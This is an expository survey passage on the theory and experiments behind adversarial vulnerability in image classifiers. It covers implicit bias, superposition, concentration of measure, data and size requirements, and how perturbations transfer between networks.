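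As the numbers of inputs, neurons and examples grow in fixed proportion, two networks with independent random W reach the same average squared error on ordinary test data, but they compute functions about as different as two functions with that error can be.

A linear simplification shows why this matters. Suppose network A's error on an input x is e_A·x and network B's is e_B·x, where e_A and e_B are equally long but point in independent random directions. The average squared error is then ‖e_A‖² for A and ‖e_B‖² for B, which are equal. Now add the same shift, of length s in the direction of e_A, to every test input. A's average squared error becomes

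‖e_A‖² × (1 + s²)

which is three times the original when s = √2. The shift has hardly any component along e_B, so B's error grows only by a factor of about 1 + s²/d. With 80 inputs, a shift of length 1.4, added to inputs of length 8.9, triples A's error and raises B's by about 2.5%.

D'Amour and colleagues' full calculation includes the ReLUs, and it agreed with simulations that used 80 inputs and were averaged over 50 repetitions. Experiments with image and medical models in the same paper show that networks of equal accuracy can also behave differently in practice.

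### Shared weak points need a shared cause

Random starting weights produce weak points that other networks are unlikely to share. Two networks with different seeds have independent leftover weights, so Melamed and colleagues' perturbations for the two networks are nearly perpendicular. With 1,500 unused directions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.03.

Nakkiran's perturbations each fool a single network, as we would expect if leftover weights caused the weak points, but he needed a specially designed attack to find them. Ordinary attacks transfer much better, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with twelve networks. Random accidents of training probably give each network some weak points of its own, but they cannot explain the ones that networks share.

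A training run also has parts that don't change with the seed, including the loss function, gradient descent and the architecture. If these tend to produce fragile networks, every run on the same data could produce a network with similar weak points, even if a robust network could also fit the data.

### Why gradient descent misses a robust network

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that this happens in networks with one hidden layer. They relied on an earlier result about what training does after a ReLU network has classified every example correctly. Under the usual losses, the weights keep growing, and only their proportions settle. The proportions satisfy the first-order conditions (a requirement that every optimum meets, but some other points also meet) for the problem

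minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

where θ contains all the weights and biases. Of the many networks that fit the data, training thus tends towards those that reach a score of 1 with small weights.

For a linear classifier, this preference improves robustness. A score of 1 puts an example at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so the smallest weights give the largest distance. An example from the paper shows that the smallest weights need not give the largest distance in a network with a hidden layer.

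One hypothetical training set has 10,000 examples, each with 10,000 inputs. Example j has the value 100 in input j and zero everywhere else. The first 5,000 examples are labeled + and the rest −. Two networks, each with one neuron per example, fit these data. The neurons for + examples add to the score, and the neurons for − examples subtract from it.

- In the robust network, neuron j computes ReLU(0.02xⱼ − 1). It outputs 1 for its own example, and for every other example the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the neuron is firmly off.
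- In the fragile network, neuron j computes ReLU(0.01xⱼ). It also outputs 1 for its own example, but for every other example the sum is exactly zero, so the slightest increase switches it on.

Raising the 5,000 inputs that belong to − examples by 0.04 each changes a + example by a perturbation of length 2.8, compared with 100 for the example itself. In the fragile network, 5,000 neurons each subtract 0.0004, and the score falls from 1 to −1. In the robust network, all 5,000 stay off and the score doesn't change. No perturbation shorter than 50 can flip the robust network's label for this example.

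Training nevertheless favours the fragile network, because ‖θ‖², the sum of the squared weights and biases, includes the biases that keep the robust network's neurons off. Even with each neuron rescaled to make this sum as small as possible, the robust network's sum is about 100 times the fragile network's.

The general theorem covers m examples of length √d that are close to perpendicular. If the largest inner product between two different examples is at most cd, with c below 1, there is a network that needs a perturbation longer than (1 − c)√d/4 on every training example. But if training reaches zero loss, the resulting network fails on every training example under one perturbation, added or subtracted depending on the label:

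z = η(y₁x₁ + … + y_m x_m)

When neither class is very rare, the length of z is at most a constant times √(d/m). If there are about as many examples as inputs, this bound stays constant as d grows, while the robust network's distance grows like √d.

The direction of z depends only on the training examples and their labels, not on the starting weights or the number of neurons. Every network of this kind trained on the same set therefore has the same weak direction, and the perturbation transfers between them. The theorem supports the view that training selects fragile networks, but not the view that the random seed determines where they fail.

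Vardi and colleagues also ran experiments on random points with random labels, using five seeds for each setting. With 1,000 inputs and about 31,600 examples, far more than the theorem allows, a perturbation much shorter than √d still flipped the predicted label of every example whose score was close to the lowest in the training set. These made up at least 92% of the examples. Increasing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons hardly affected the length required. Because the labels were random, z could not help predict labels on new points, so networks can share a weak point that is not a useful feature.

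The theorem has a narrow scope. If p is the largest inner product between two examples, the number of examples, m, can be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)). For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, that is 1,024 examples even if they are all perpendicular to each other. A second version applies the limit only to the examples with the lowest score. The theorem also applies only to the training examples themselves, and it describes a network after unlimited training. In their experiments, Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far longer than developers normally would.

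### Averaging features

Many photographs show similar things, so photographs are not close to perpendicular to one another. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extends the argument to data in clusters. On such data, training finds networks that classify new examples well but are vulnerable to small perturbations, even though robust networks exist.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, worked out what the neurons learn in such a case. Their data have k clusters, for example different breeds of dog and cat. The cluster centres have length √d and are perpendicular to one another. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and each example is a cluster centre plus random noise. A robust network can give each cluster its own neuron. Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent from small initial weights instead makes each neuron's weights a nearly equal average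 of the cluster centres in one class.

Averaging makes the network fragile because one perturbation can move an input away from every cluster in its class at once. Suppose d = 10,000 and there are 100 clusters with centres μ₁ to μ₁₀₀, half labelled + and half −. Let w₊ be the sum of the + centres and w₋ the sum of the − centres, and let the network's score be ReLU(w₊·x) − ReLU(w₋·x). At the centre of a + cluster, the score is 10,000. Subtracting a hundredth of every + centre from this input lowers w₊·x by 100 for each of the 50 + clusters, and adding a hundredth of every − centre raises w₋·x by 100 for each of the 50 − clusters. Both dot products are then 5,000, so the input lies on the decision boundary.

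This perturbation has a length of 10. Changing the output of a classifier that picks the nearest centre would require a perturbation of length about 71, half the distance between two centres. In general, averaging reduces the required length from the order of √d to the order of √(d/k), so more varied classes make the network more fragile.

Melamed and colleagues' first remedy would not help here, because the starting weights in this proof are already small. Li and colleagues proved that more detailed labels do help. A network trained to identify the individual clusters learns separate features, and merging its answers into the original two classes gives a classifier with the best possible order of robustness. They report that more detailed labels also improved robustness in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

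Averaging also depends on the non-linear function in each neuron. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) analyses clustered data of the same kind and replaces the ReLU with a polynomial version. Neurons then tend to learn the centres of single clusters, and the network becomes much more robust. Since the training data are the same in both cases, they alone cannot determine the weak points.

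### What the architecture prefers

Architecture affects which of several equally predictive cues a network uses. In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) made artificial images with two channels, either of which was enough to determine the label. In each channel, the two classes lay on either side of a flat boundary, at a distance of 1 from it in the first channel and 0.5 in the second. A classifier that makes the best use of both channels keeps the examples about 1.1 from its boundary. One that uses only the second channel can be equally accurate, but it keeps them only 0.5 away.

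They trained a ResNet-18 on many versions of this task that differed only in the pixel pattern containing each cue. Because of its architecture, a network's output responds more strongly to some patterns than to others even before training. When the architecture favoured the patterns for both cues, the trained network behaved like the most robust classifier. For many other combinations of patterns, it ignored one channel completely. A plain fully connected network showed no such variation.

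In another experiment, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added an artificial channel with a simple linear cue to CIFAR-10 photographs sorted into two groups. The fully connected network always relied on the cue. The ResNet-18 and a smaller convolutional network did so only when the cue matched a pattern their architecture favors. Otherwise they used the photographs, although these gave lower test accuracy and required a more complicated boundary. The results are averages over three seeds. The researchers did not measure how well attacks transferred, but a preference built into the architecture would tend to give every seed the same weak points.

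### Features that share directions

Researchers who study the internal workings of networks often treat a feature, such as stripes or wheels, as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with m dimensions can hold only m perpendicular directions. If most features are absent from most inputs, a network can store more than m of them by letting their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, which means that activating one feature also changes the readings of others.

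Suppose a network must find the largest of four numbers, x₁ to x₄, but its hidden layer has only two dimensions. It can put features 1 and 3 at opposite ends of one axis and features 2 and 4 at opposite ends of the other. It then stores just two numbers, x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₄, and reads four scores from them:

x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄, x₃ − x₁, x₄ − x₂

For the input (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0), the scores are 0.6, 0.5, −0.6 and −0.5, and the network correctly answers 1. Raising x₃ from 0 to 0.11 lowers the first score to 0.49, so the network answers 2, although x₁ is still the largest input. If features 1 and 3 rarely occur together, ordinary test data is unlikely to reveal the problem. A network with four hidden dimensions could keep the features separate, and then this perturbation would not change its answer.

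Another training run might pair feature 1 with feature 4 and feature 2 with feature 3. Raising x₃ would then lower the score for 2 instead, and the network would still output 1. Both networks have weak points because they have too few dimensions, but the weak points are in different places.

In a larger layer, many small overlaps add up. If 100 features are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 0.2. Changing one feature by 0.1 alters the reading of another by only 0.02, but changing the other 99 by 0.1 each, all in the harmful direction, alters it by about 2.

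### Experiments on superposition

Gorton and Lewis tested the connection in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 such networks on data in which features were present with a probability between 1 and 0.1. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them per dimension. The networks also became more vulnerable to L2 perturbations a tenth as long as the average input, except for a dip in vulnerability when features formed opposite pairs.

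They then reversed the experiment by training networks adversarially, which made the networks store fewer features per dimension. In the example they examined, the average interference between features was half that of an ordinary network. Many adversarially trained networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so how the features overlap seems to matter as well.

For real images, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with different amounts of adversarial training. They could not measure superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's output from a few active features in a large dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the outputs of more robust networks more accurately, which suggests that these networks store fewer overlapping features. But adversarial training may make a network robust by removing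 fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues' account would predict. That would also leave fewer features to reconstruct, so the result doesn't show that less overlap made the networks robust.

PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack left it almost unchanged at 128. The increase under PGD is consistent with an attack that works by activating many interfering features, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary images could also respond erratically to unusual ones.

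Gorton and Lewis also suggest why a network can learn from perturbed images with wrong labels. If a perturbation towards "frog" activates many useful features that overlap with the frog direction, a new network could learn parts of those features from it. They did not test this explanation or measure transfer.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, measured transfer on a larger version of the four-number task. Each class has one or more inputs, the correct label is the class with the largest total, and the network passes all the inputs through a narrow linear layer. They could compute the correct label after any perturbation, so they counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed while the correct label stayed the same. None of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded when the layer had as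 many dimensions as there were classes.

When there were fewer dimensions than classes, the perturbations that PGD found nearly matched the most harmful direction computed from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This close match is unsurprising, because in a linear network the gradient of the difference between two scores is exactly that direction.

The transfer results are more informative. Stevinson and colleagues varied which inputs tend to be active together, trained networks with different seeds on each kind of data, and compared 45 pairs of networks for each kind.

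| Correlations in the data | Arrangement of features across seeds | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Varies freely | 5% |
| Each class occurs with one partner | Partners perpendicular, the rest free | 33% |
| Classes form a ring, and neighbours occur together | Nearly identical | 98% |

Features that often occur together interfere most often, so training tends to move them apart. When correlations are strong, there is only one good arrangement, and training reaches it from every seed, up to a rotation that doesn't change which perturbations are harmful. Without correlations, the arrangement depends on the seed. In this task, the narrow layer makes the networks vulnerable, and the data determine how much the weak points vary from run to run.

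### Evidence from image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues looked for the same patterns in Vision Transformers trained on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. For each attack, they compared its effect on the scores of uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. When the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation was 0.89. The overlaps had a correlation of 0.99 across five seeds, and related classes such as cats and dogs had similar directions. This counts against the idea that the arrangement is random.

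These networks were unusually constrained, however, and the one with two dimensions reached only 58.7% accuracy. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3%, but the correlation between predicted and actual effects was only 0.16. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers have more than enough dimensions to keep ten class directions apart, yet small perturbations still make them misclassify images, so overlap between class directions can't be the main cause of their vulnerability. Earlier layers may store many more features, but the directions of those features are unknown, which makes the explanation much harder to test there.

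A strong penalty on large weights can bring the overlaps back without a narrow layer. In a transformer with 384 dimensions before the output, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variance from 29 to 6. The correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues warn that standard regularisation may create weak points in this way. But the correlation describes the pattern of an attack, and a network with a higher correlation isn't necessarily easier to fool.

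A weight penalty can help or harm robustness. It removes the leftover weights in Melamed and colleagues' model, but it can also push features into fewer dimensions. Vardi and colleagues' example shows that the network with the smallest weights may be the fragile one. It isn't known which effect dominates in a large image classifier. Most of the proofs concern networks with one hidden layer and artificial data. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet-18 to see whether its robustness changed. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, and they expect other causes to matter more in networks with spare capacity.

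## The view that high dimension, limited data and limited size make weak points unavoidable

In the proofs about gradient descent, a robust network exists that fits the data equally well, but training doesn't find it. A more pessimistic view is that robust networks are so rare, or so hard to identify, that it hardly matters which solution training returns. Images have thousands of dimensions, and both the training set and the network may be too small to handle so many. If so, almost every network a developer can obtain has weak points near most images.

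### Errors near almost every point

The argument from dimension relies on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to any set that covers a substantial share of the space. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines this with a function α(t), the largest share of the space that can lie further than t from a set covering at least half of it. On a high-dimensional sphere, α(t) shrinks exponentially as t grows.

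Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied the idea to the set of points that a classifier gets wrong. Their task was to tell whether a point in d dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. Suppose a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, with p at least one half. They proved that the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

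Φ⁻¹(p) / √d

where Φ⁻¹ is the function used in randomized smoothing. With 500 dimensions and 99% accuracy, this is 2.33/√500, or 0.10. Two random points on the same sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes.

For a given error rate, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a single cap around one pole. Each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions, so nearly all of the sphere lies close to the equator. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere therefore starts at a height of only 0.10, and about 98% of the sphere is within 0.2 of it. In three dimensions, a 1% cap starts at a height of 0.98, and a point on the equator is 1.27 away from it. In 500 dimensions, the average distance doubles only when the error rate falls from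 1% to about 2 in a million.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a version of PGD that stayed on the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. They also trained 60 networks, using three architectures, five amounts of data and four random starts for each combination. Whenever they could measure the error rate, the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical limit.

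The theorem doesn't determine where the errors lie, so the weak points it makes unavoidable may differ between networks. One network could have its cap at the north pole and another at the south pole, and a perturbation towards one cap would lead away from the other.

The theorem also does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network whose hidden neurons square their inputs, which makes the decision boundary an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients. The network is perfect if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. All of them did when the training data were unlimited, but most did not when the network was trained on a million examples. The network trained on a million examples still made no errors on 20 million random points, because the effects of coefficients that were too large and too small cancelled out on a typical point. On this task, the weak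 points came from limited data and disappeared with more data.

### Robust classifiers exist for real images

Unlike points spread evenly over a sphere, photographs and digits vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a classifier's errors could lie far out along a direction of high variance. Gilmer and colleagues constructed such a set of errors for MNIST, which contained 1% of the digits and had an average distance to it of 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3, far below what the geometry of the data allows. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also says that concentration of measure probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

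Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances in each data set. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

| Data set | Between training images | From test to training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
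| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that withstands every perturbation smaller than r. It picks the class that contains the image nearest to the input. After a perturbation smaller than r, the input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on perturbation size.

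Yang and colleagues left out a few duplicate or very noisy images, including three of the 73,257 in SVHN's training set. They also acknowledge that they measured samples rather than the whole distribution. The larger difficulty is that building the classifier in the proof requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, so the proof shows that a robust classifier exists but not how to learn one.

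The other common argument that robust classifiers exist appeals to human vision. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, treat it as proof, since people label the images and small perturbations rarely affect their judgement. But the experiment that Buckner cites and the labelling test by Bartoldson and colleagues both found that such perturbations have some effect on human judgement. Human accuracy under the worst perturbation is unknown, because nobody can run a gradient search through a person's visual system.

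### Too few examples to find them

A training set can be large enough to learn an accurate classifier but too small to learn a robust one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple model in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). The label y is +1 or −1, and the input x is yθ plus independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate, where θ is an unknown d-dimensional vector with norm about √d. If σ is at most a small multiple of d^(1/4), one labelled example is enough for 99% accuracy. If the classifier must also withstand L∞ perturbations of size up to ε, where ε doesn't shrink as d grows, ε²√d examples are enough, up to a constant factor. Every learning algorithm needs at least that many, up to a logarithmic factor.

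Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1, and σ = 5. A linear classifier uses one example labelled + as its weight vector w, so each weight is 1 plus noise of typical size 5. On new + examples, the score w·x averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change each coordinate of the input by up to 0.5 can lower the score by half the sum of the absolute weights, or about 20,300. The classifier then mislabels nearly every example.

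Averaging 100 examples reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 0.5. The score still averages about 10,000, but its standard deviation falls to about 560. The same attack now lowers the score by only about 5,000, so the classifier withstands it on nearly every example. The noise did little harm to accuracy on ordinary inputs because it mostly cancels out on them, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that lines up with it.

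In Schmidt and colleagues' proof, the attacker needs only one perturbation per class and doesn't adapt it to the classifier. Too little data can therefore give different classifiers the same weak points. In this respect, the argument from data differs from the argument about spheres.

The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends heavily on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed inputs that are all +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each input to +1 or −1 before classification removes this need. Most MNIST pixels are almost black or white, and adding a similar rounding step to a network brought it close to the best robust accuracy of the time at a budget of 0.1. The extra examples may not need labels. For the model with normal noise, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves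 that one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones can produce a robust classifier.

Prach and Lampert constructed a more extreme case. All inputs but the last are randomly +1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function φ of them. The last input equals the label times a tiny number δ. A classifier that uses only the last input is always right, but a perturbation of size δ can set that input to zero. A robust classifier must therefore compute φ from the other inputs.

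For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 23 inputs. The first 22 have 4,194,304 possible combinations, and the training set can include at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, a learning algorithm can only guess once the last input is gone, so its robust accuracy is at most 50.6% on average over all possible functions φ. Yet a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists for every φ. This answers the argument from class separation by showing that a robust classifier can exist even when it is impossible to learn from the available data.

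The function φ in this proof has no pattern, whereas a network can surely learn something about unseen trucks from the shape of those it has seen. The theorem therefore doesn't show how much data a network needs for photographs. Experiments do suggest that training sets are too small. When Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, it fitted the whole training set under attack but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images. Prach and Lampert found that more training data reliably improved robust performance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also found that some directions containing only a tiny part of the variance in CIFAR-10 were enough for good ordinary accuracy, so an ordinary classifier can use information that a robust one cannot. Robust accuracy has risen well beyond 47% since 2018, partly because of larger training sets, although Bartoldson and colleagues'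 formulas predict a ceiling.

### Too few weights for a smooth fit

The argument from network size concerns smoothness. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. If the constant is small, a small perturbation can't change the output much. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

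√(nd / p)

up to logarithmic factors. Fitting the labels at all takes roughly n parameters, but keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 takes roughly nd.

Their theorem has three assumptions:

- **The parameters have limited size, and small changes to them change the function only slightly.** Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with enormous weights that break the law. For networks with one hidden layer, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on the weights, at the cost of one logarithmic factor. Such a network needs about one hidden neuron per training example to be smooth.
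- **The inputs satisfy isoperimetry.** Any smooth function must be nearly constant over most of the space, as on a high-dimensional sphere. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves only the weaker bound √(n/p) for arbitrary distributions, so about n parameters may be enough for some data.
- **The labels contain noise, and the model fits part of it.** On average, its squared error on the training examples must fall below the variance of the noise. Otherwise, even a small class of models could contain a smooth function that fits well enough. Stopping training early can avoid the law for this reason.

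The proof starts with one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L and random labels of +1 and −1. Because of isoperimetry, the function can't be near +1 on a large part of the space and near −1 on another large part. One of the two parts has probability at most about e^(−d/L²), so the function fits all n examples with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. For one of them to have a fair chance of fitting all n examples, p must be at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

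A data set the size of CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. For the network of 1.65 million weights that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained on random labels, √(nd/p) is about 10. With inputs of length 1, a slope of 10 can take the output from +1 to −1 over a distance of 0.2. √(nd/p) falls to 1 only when the network has about 154 million weights.

These figures ignore constants, which matter a great deal here. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the law with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512. For the network above, this version only guarantees that the Lipschitz constant is above a bound smaller than 0.02, which is too low to rule out anything of interest. Peter didn't try to find the best constants, so the true requirement could be much stricter.

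Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments on MNIST, in a passage they call highly speculative. They replaced the 784 pixels with an effective dimension of between 15 and 150, because digits vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows. With that change, the law gives 1 to 10 million parameters, while robust networks in the experiments had between about 200,000 and 3 million. A similar estimate for ImageNet gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times as many as robust networks had at the time. The effective dimension is uncertain by a factor of ten, so the rough agreement on MNIST is weak evidence for the law.

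Size also doesn't guarantee robustness. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) in which models with a random, untrained first layer stayed fragile at every size, by one measure of sensitivity. The law covers only the steepest part of a function, as Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri point out in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, so it can't explain why weak points lie near most images. A 2026 result by von Berg and colleagues, which Peter also summarises, comes closer to explaining this. It applies to classifiers that fit n examples and come from a finite class of e^p candidates, with p at least n. The expected distance from an input to the decision boundary is then at most of order p/(n√d), which is about 0.018 when p equals n and d is 3,072, again ignoring constants.

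The number of parameters a network needs depends on how robust it must be. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) studies ReLU networks that memorise N examples and give the same label to every input within a small radius of each one. For a very small radius, about √N parameters are enough, the same as for memorising without robustness. The number required grows with the radius. Developers want networks that classify new images robustly, which is harder than memorising examples robustly.

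### Networks with random weights

Theorems about networks with random weights give the most literal support to the claim that almost every network is fragile. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) analyses random ReLU networks whose layers become much narrower from input to output. For most such networks and most inputs x, following the gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output, where d is the number of input dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, ‖x‖/√d is about 1.8% of ‖x‖.

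In high dimension, a step much shorter than the input can flip the sign of a random linear function. If w has length 1 and a random direction, and x has length √d, then w·x is typically about 1 in size, so a step of about 1 along w can flip its sign. Bartlett and colleagues proved that random ReLU networks of fixed depth are nearly linear around a given input, for a wide range of layer widths. Near-linearity also explains why attacks are easy to find, which concentration of measure does not. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that one step along the gradient is enough to find an adversarial example for networks with one hidden layer.

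Later theorems cover more kinds of network. *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2023) removed the limit on width and allowed many non-linear functions besides the ReLU. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extended the result to convolutional networks, though its proof doesn't provide a way to find the perturbation. However, Bartlett and colleagues showed that if the number of layers grows fast enough with d, a random network computes an almost constant function, so no nearby input has a different label.

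These results don't depend on the data, so they hold even for tasks that have a robust solution. But they describe networks before training, when accuracy is no better than chance. The weight settings that fit a large data set are a tiny fraction of all settings, so all of them may lack a property that most settings have. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear. The proofs about networks trained by gradient descent need much stronger assumptions about the data.

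Daniely and Schacham also ran a small test on trained networks. They scaled MNIST digits so that ‖x‖/√d was 1, trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, and attacked 1,000 examples. For most examples, gradient descent found an adversarial perturbation a few units long, not far from the scale in the theorem. But adversarial training also starts from random weights and produces much more robust networks, so networks that are fragile at initialization don't have to stay fragile after training.

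The random-weight theorems also give no reason to expect different networks to share weak points. The weak directions of two independent random networks are nearly perpendicular, as are those that come from the leftover weights in Melamed and colleagues' model.

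## Whether a perturbation made for one network fools another

If the data determine a network's weak points, a perturbation made for one network should fool any other network trained for the same task on similar data, even one with a different architecture. If the random seed determines them, the perturbation should fail on a network trained with a different seed. If they come from the parts of training that stay the same from run to run, as in the proof by Vardi and colleagues, the perturbation should still work when the seed changes but work less well when the architecture or the training method changes.

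The arguments from high dimension don't agree on a prediction, since only some of them determine the direction of the weak points.

Published transfer rates range from 0 to 100%, so none of these predictions holds in every case. Much of the variation comes from how researchers make the perturbation, especially how large they make it.

### Just past the boundary

Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between two MNIST networks that each had two hidden layers, with 100 neurons per layer in one and 200 in the other. Both classified every training image correctly. Perturbations made against the smaller network caused a 6.6% error rate on the larger one, and perturbations made against the larger network caused a 20.3% error rate on the smaller one. The typical change was about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors on either network, and noise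 of 0.3 caused error rates of only 4 to 5%. The networks shared some weaknesses, but most of the perturbations didn't transfer.

These rates are low partly because the attack searched for the smallest change that works. Such a change ends just past the boundary of the network under attack, so it may not cross the boundary of a second network, even if the two boundaries are almost the same. For example, the fragile classifier B from the two-weight example has weights (1, 10), and a similar classifier has weights (1, 9). Moving the point (1, 0) straight down flips B's label after a distance of 0.1 and the other classifier's after 0.111. A change of 0.105 therefore fools only B, although the two have nearly the same weakness, while a change of 0.12 fools both.

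Szegedy and colleagues saw the same effect when they enlarged their perturbations to 0.1 per pixel. For this experiment, they trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half of MNIST and a third on the other half. Each cell below gives the error rates on test images in both directions. Without perturbation, the networks misclassified about 2% of the test images.

| Pair of networks | Smallest perturbation (about 0.06) | Enlarged to 0.1 |
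|---|---|---|
| Same half, different layer sizes | 26.2% and 6.3% | 98% and 96% |
| Different halves, same layer sizes | 5.9% and 8.2% | 43% and 27% |
| Different halves, different layer sizes | 5.1% and 8.2% | 22% and 50% |
| Random noise of the same size | 2.2 to 2.6% | 2.6 to 2.8% |

Once enlarged, perturbations made for one network almost always fooled others trained on the same images. They fooled networks trained on the other half far less often, whether or not the layer sizes matched. The networks in the top row therefore probably share some of their weaknesses because they learned peculiarities of the same sample of digits, the cause that Tanay and Griffin emphasised. Even so, the rates of 22 to 50% across the two halves are about ten times the effect of noise or more, and shared training images can't explain them. With only one network of each kind, the differences between individual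 rates may not mean much.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance between two networks' decision boundaries. They moved each MNIST test image in a straight line until one network's classification changed, then found the point on the same line where the second network's classification changed. In the direction of an adversarial perturbation, the first boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in the L2 norm, and the second was 0.32 from the first. A perturbation about a fifth longer than needed to fool the first network would typically fool both.

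The boundaries were also close in directions unrelated to an attack. Tramèr and colleagues compared a neural network with two simpler classifiers, a logistic regression and a support vector machine. They moved images towards the nearest image of another class, and towards random points that the classifier put in another class. For most pairs of models and most directions, the two boundaries were closer to each other than either was to the image. This is better evidence than transfer alone that the models' overall functions are similar, because transfer tests only the directions an attack finds.

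### Many shared directions, and a case with none

One gradient gives one direction of attack, but an image usually has many. Tramèr and colleagues estimated how many by looking for perturbations that are perpendicular to one another and still point partly along the gradient. Geometry limits their number. If g is the gradient and the unit vectors r₁ to r_k are perpendicular to one another, the squares of their cosines with g add up to at most 1. If every cosine must be at least α, then

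k ≤ 1/α²

and they proved that this number is attainable as long as it doesn't exceed the number of inputs. With α = 0.15, for example, there are 44 such directions. Each of them raises the loss only 15% as fast as the gradient itself, so the method finds many successful directions only when the budget is several times the minimum.

With an L2 budget of 5, about three times the average distance to the decision boundary, a search found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions per image that fooled one fully connected MNIST network. Of these, 24.87 also fooled a deeper network. Random combinations of the directions, scaled to the full budget, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89% of the time. Adversarial perturbations thus fill a region with many dimensions, and the two networks share a large part of it. Two convolutional networks shared less. The search found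 15.18 directions on one, of which only 2.24 transferred to the other, though random combinations still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

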